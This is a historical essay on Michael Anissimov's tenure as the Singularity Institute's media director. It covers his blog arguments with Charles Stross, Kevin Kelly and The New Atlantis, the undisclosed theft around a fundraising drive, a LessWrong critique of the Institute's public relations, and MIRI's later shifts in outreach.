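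No post about the theft is known from either blog, but Accelerating Future is offline, so a post there can't be ruled out. The Institute launched its $100,000 challenge about a month after discovering the theft and did not mention the theft in the launch post. Anissimov also did not mention it in the part of his February appeal that LessWrong copied. The court case was a good reason to withhold details, and existing donors had probably received Vassar's email. But someone who first learned of the challenge from Khan's blog could have given money without knowing that the Institute had just lost more than $100,000 to theft.

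## Speaking for himself and for the Institute

Anissimov was answering critics on Accelerating Future before it became his job. By mid-June 2008 he had posted a reply to Richard Jones, who doubted that enthusiasts' hopes for molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of tiny machines to build products atom by atom, would work out. The reply is offline, but Wood admired it and thought it refuted Jones step by step. Anissimov may have had some role at the Institute that year, but he was not yet its media director, and the Institute had chosen to concentrate on AI, so any mistake he made about nanotechnology was his own. After he became media director, readers could reasonably wonder whether he was speaking for the Institute.

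### Answering Stross and Popular Science

One of his bluntest replies dates from about the time he took the job. The science fiction writer Charles Stross had dismissed the Singularity in a "21st Century FAQ", and Futurismic's *Zingback! Anissimov vs Stross* (2009) quoted Anissimov's response on 5 March. Anissimov wrote that Stross's novel *Accelerando* "sucked". He argued that people could engineer and enhance intelligence, and that early forms of the necessary technology already existed. Even if nobody ever built a qualitatively better mind, he wrote, copying minds as software or linking brains through computers would multiply the power of human thought a hundred to a thousand times.

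A reader called the remark about the novel "cheap and small-minded". Another objected to Anissimov's earlier statement that a technology mattered to humanity's future largely through its effect on the creation of superintelligence, and that the rest was "just decoration". This reader asked whether the "decoration" included a cure for AIDS. Anissimov promised in the comments to be nicer, but said he felt entitled to an occasional slight rant.

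The discussion improved when Stross joined in. He explained that people couldn't count on a Singularity arriving in time to save them, just as an engineer can't design a machine around a material that nobody has invented. He was also unsure whether a Singularity would be good for humanity. Anissimov replied that many of its advocates thought a successful Singularity might never happen, and that any missing technology was a reason to invest more in the work. This reply made a better case for the Institute than his original post, because a reader could accept Stross's doubts and still support the research. Anissimov wrote it as "a pro-Singularity thinker" and did not mention the Institute.

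Anissimov also answered ten questions from Popular Science about the Singularity, probably in October 2009, when Stuart Fox (2009) covered the New York Summit for the magazine. If that date is right, Anissimov had been media director for most of the year. Fox came away thinking that Kurzweil was on to something, but he doubted that a digital brain would become conscious on its own. He also expected neuroscientists to keep finding new complexities in the brain, which would delay the Singularity. No copy of Anissimov's answers has turned up, so it is unclear whether he addressed these doubts or gave his title.

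The job changed Anissimov's position more than his manner. In 2008 he argued with a sceptic as an enthusiast. By October 2009, replying to a magazine that had just covered the Summit was part of his work, even though he did it on his own blog.

### Signs of overlap

The biography that Socrates published in June 2010 first introduced Anissimov as media director of the Institute and fundraising director for North America at the Lifeboat Foundation. It then described his blog and its six million visits. It also credited him with briefing representatives of organisations such as the US Navy on behalf of the Institute and the foundation. The blog's traffic made him a more valuable spokesman, and his titles gave his opinions more weight.

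The Lifeboat Foundation also worked on existential risk, so he was raising money for two charities that appealed to many of the same people. In June 2011 he used the blog to promote the *Existential Risk Reduction Career Network*, which could help both. The network's LessWrong announcement described it as a place for people who wanted to donate substantial amounts, relative to their income, to organisations such as the Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Lifeboat Foundation. Anissimov asked his readers to give at least 5% of their income or find a job through the network. For someone earning $50,000, 5% was $2,500 a year, but most of the LessWrong readers who reported gifts after his 2010 appeal had given $100 or less. One of his readers compared him to Harold Camping, the preacher who had predicted that the world would begin to end that May.

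Anissimov's domain also hosted McCabe's blog and the archive of Vassar's writing. A visitor could read the Institute's media director, its president and one of its publicists in one place, although hosting friends' work does not make a website official. Anissimov also did Institute business through personal accounts, including his Vimeo channel and Gmail address.

No surviving quotation from Accelerating Future includes a disclaimer separating Anissimov's opinions from the Institute's. This is weak evidence that he never had one, because bloggers usually put such notices in a sidebar or on an "About" page, which people rarely copy when they quote a post.

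It is impossible to tell who wrote one long reply to a critic. On 31 January 2013 a blog about the future reposted "Think Twice", a response to Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired. The blog gave no author or source for the piece, which appeared on the same page as Alex Mensing's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012). Anissimov could have written it for either blog, but so could someone else close to the Institute.

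Kelly had criticised what he called "thinkism", the belief that a sufficiently intelligent machine could solve problems just by thinking, and used an article by the Institute as an example. He argued that even a brilliant AI would have to run experiments, and that living cells would not speed up for it. The reply to Kelly began with discoveries that people could have made much earlier. Ancient civilisations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded balloon flight was in 1783. The writer then suggested that an AI could run experiments faster, use less material, run many at once and choose better ones from the start. Laboratory robots could already test 1,536 compounds at the same time.

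The last example only partly answers Kelly. Running a thousand tests at once helps if each is short, but it does not shorten a test that must last years, such as a trial of whether a drug prolongs life. The writer's better point was that doctors might repair the damage of ageing without fully understanding how cells work, which could make some slow experiments unnecessary.

The writer also reproduced a whole section of a paper by Muehlhauser and Salamon on the advantages an AI would have over people, such as the ability to copy itself. He or she then remarked that Kelly probably didn't understand these advantages. If Anissimov wrote the reply, it combined the Institute's research with his own impatience.

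### The quarrel with The New Atlantis

The New Atlantis had a blog called Futurisms. First Things' *Anti Transhumanism Blog at New Atlantis* quotes its purpose as "critiquing the project to re-engineer humanity". Anissimov was one of the blog's regular subjects, and The New Atlantis has fifteen posts tagged with his name.

An early exchange with The New Atlantis began in November 2009, when Anissimov posted on Accelerating Future about religious critics of transhumanism. He wrote that they wanted immortality as much as he did but thought "they can get it through magic". The New Atlantis replied on 29 November that calling an argument religious does not refute it, and that none of the Futurisms writers had made the argument he attributed to them.

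Anissimov was much more conciliatory in the comments under that reply. The surviving copy omits the commenters' names, but one refers to "my post" and is almost certainly Anissimov. He conceded that the post was not a refutation and offered to read the journal's arguments charitably. He also asked whether its writers wanted to ban all human enhancement or only regulate it carefully, and said he favoured some form of careful regulation.

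Yudkowsky also joined in, challenging the journal to name one paper by an opponent of human enhancement that engaged with advanced transhumanist writing. He included himself in his short list of advanced writers. When a Futurisms writer named several papers, Yudkowsky conceded that one book chapter seemed "reasonably engaged". Someone then quoted his list back with his name beneath it and added, "I think this speaks for itself." A careless post on a personal blog had drawn the Institute's best-known researcher into a public argument that reflected poorly on him.

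The malware trouble started in the spring of 2011, when Google flagged Accelerating Future as unsafe. Anissimov posted a notice asking readers to be patient while he backed up and reinstalled everything. The New Atlantis asked whether the problem should be called "an infestation of unfriendly un-AI". Anissimov replied that he always stressed that technology fails, and that only transhumanism drew attention to the technologies whose failure could cause human extinction. A commenter pointed out that engineers warn about possible failures all the time.

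He then wrote a post called "Security is Paramount", arguing that the relative safety of modern life was an aberration and that new forms of intelligence could make Hitler and Stalin look like amateurs. The writer at The New Atlantis was unimpressed and accused Anissimov, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and others of being "a sort of disinformation campaign", arguing that their talk of caution reassured other transhumanists that someone was handling the dangers, so nobody had to slow down. The writer's best evidence was a post in which Anissimov had supported deliberately warming the planet. Anissimov had soon deleted it, explaining that the costs were uncertain and that the warming might release methane and become catastrophic.

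The geoengineering example shows that he could publish before thinking about the risks. But he had also changed his mind and given a reason, as a cautious person should. The broader accusation is hard to answer, because any further warning from him could count as more disinformation. One of the journal's own readers asked whether transhumanists were supposed to stop writing about ethics.

Stross started the next exchange with his essay "Three arguments against the singularity", which Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) publicised on 22 June. He expected machines to become more attentive to people's needs, without any sudden leap in intelligence, and saw possible reasons to regulate AI research heavily. In his reply, quoted in The New Atlantis' *revolution within reason*, Anissimov wrote, "We are willing to do whatever it takes, within reason", to achieve a good Singularity.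 He added, "Governments are not going to stop us", and said that if one country shut them down, they would go to another.

Anissimov did not explain who "we" were. In his 2009 argument with Stross, the word had meant people who supported the Singularity, and he probably meant the same here. But he was now media director of the Institute, which had planned to build such an AI itself, so a reader who knew his job could easily have thought he was stating its intentions. His statement also fit poorly with the caution the Institute had promised in its 2004 bulletin. The New Atlantis ignored the ambiguity and gave little weight to the words "within reason" when it compared his attitude to "crusading totalitarianism".

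Alex Knapp of Forbes also took up Stross's argument, and Anissimov replied in "Responding to Alex Knapp at Forbes". He kept to the argument in that post, comparing AI with flight and pointing out that people had not needed to copy a bird to build an aircraft.

In the deleted malware post, which came later, he admitted that he didn't "know jack about viruses" and joked that The New Atlantis would use this as evidence against the Singularity. The journal's writer, who had a degree in computer science, replied that anyone hoping to make AI safe ought to understand computer security. The writer also argued that nobody could guarantee that very complex software would behave in a particular way, let alone one as sophisticated as being "friendly".

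A critic used Anissimov's malware problem as an amusing way to introduce a serious criticism of Friendly AI. The criticism applied to the Institute's whole research programme and had very little to do with the malware. Anissimov was a writer, and his trouble with a web server did not indicate whether the Institute's researchers could design a safe AI.

Anissimov then made things worse by deleting the joke, a reader's comment that criticised it, another comment that referred to it, and eventually the whole post. His reason for these deletions is unknown. The New Atlantis had saved the original and published it. An offhand joke about viruses would probably have been forgotten in a week, but the deletions let the journal accuse him of "silent censorship".

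In these five posts, the journal's writers never mentioned that Anissimov worked for the Institute. They treated him as a prominent transhumanist, and at one point as someone trying to make his name as the responsible transhumanist. The damage to the Institute was therefore indirect. Some of the ridicule aimed at him extended to its ideas, but the writers did not ask the Institute to answer for what he had written.

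### The case for a personal voice

A personal blog let Anissimov reply quickly, say what he thought, and concede a point in public without asking whether the Institute agreed. He was most persuasive in these arguments when he dropped the sarcasm and explained himself in comment sections. An official statement would rarely have led to a conversation like the one with Stross in 2009, and the Institute would have had to find readers for it, whereas Anissimov already had readers.

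The drawback was that the Institute could be blamed for posts it had never approved. There is no sign that anyone there reviewed Anissimov's posts on Accelerating Future, and Muehlhauser's farewell suggests that he could write what he liked. A disclaimer would have made clear who was formally responsible, but a donor or an academic could still have judged the Institute by its media director's behaviour. The Institute could easily have limited the risk by asking him to answer critics of its work on the Institute blog and keep his reviews of science fiction novels on his own.

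### The wider argument about public relations

In August 2010, around the time of that year's Summit, a graduate student in pure mathematics argued on LessWrong that the Institute's staff were putting people off. The post, *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), was mainly about Yudkowsky and did not mention Anissimov. The student reasoned that when people hear a claim they find incredible, they think less of the speaker and of any cause the speaker supports, so a supporter of work on existential risk who makes such claims can leave listeners less interested in the subject than before.

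The student's main example was Yudkowsky's answer when asked what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Yudkowsky had said that Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and that a colleague had the job of recognising another Yudkowsky if one appeared. The student had met many smart people during graduate school, and most who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find his claims credible. The student concluded that donating to the Institute probably did more harm than good, and urged donors to withhold their money until the Institute required its staff to be more careful.

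The post reported two responses from people at the Institute. Carl Shulman accepted that the Institute had somewhat harmed the cause's reputation but thought its overall effect was positive. Vassar, as the student understood him, thought that anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be much use. The student admitted that this might misrepresent Vassar and invited him to clarify. If the account was accurate, it would help explain why Anissimov had so much freedom, since a president who didn't mind losing offended readers had little reason to check his media director's posts.

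Several LessWrong members agreed with the criticism. A recent arrival said it was, if anything, an understatement, and called the treatment of Roko Mijic, who had just left the site after a dispute, an "extreme PR disaster". Mijic was the blogger whose half-joking post had helped persuade Wood to attend the 2009 Summit. Others argued about whether outsiders would take the community for a cult. Two members who went through the same two published checklists disagreed about whether it probably qualified as one under both or probably didn't.

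The student's evidence was thin. It came from one person's acquaintances, who were all likely to be harder to impress than the general public, and it left out anyone Yudkowsky had attracted to the subject. Shulman's claim about the overall effect could be true even if all those acquaintances had been put off. In February 2014 the student added a note saying that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture of the Institute. The student wrote that the concerns had been legitimate but less important than they seemed at the time, and that they no longer applied to MIRI.

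The same reasoning applies to Anissimov's quarrels. A reader who first read about Friendly AI in his reply to Stross might have remembered his defiant remarks about governments and forgotten the argument. Nobody measured how many people reacted that way, or how many found his bluntness appealing.

### Less outreach, then more

The Institute sold the Summit to Singularity University in December 2012, and Anissimov left the following month. His reasons are unknown, but the sale removed the largest regular event he had to publicise, which may explain the timing. In April 2013 MIRI published a strategy for the year that shifted effort from public outreach to mathematical research on Friendly AI, so it no longer needed a media director who could keep up a running argument with magazines and novelists.

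MIRI returned to public communication in 2024. In January it announced that policy and communications would take priority over its technical research, and in May it published a communications strategy aimed mainly at persuading governments to halt development of the most advanced AI systems. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made that case to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025.
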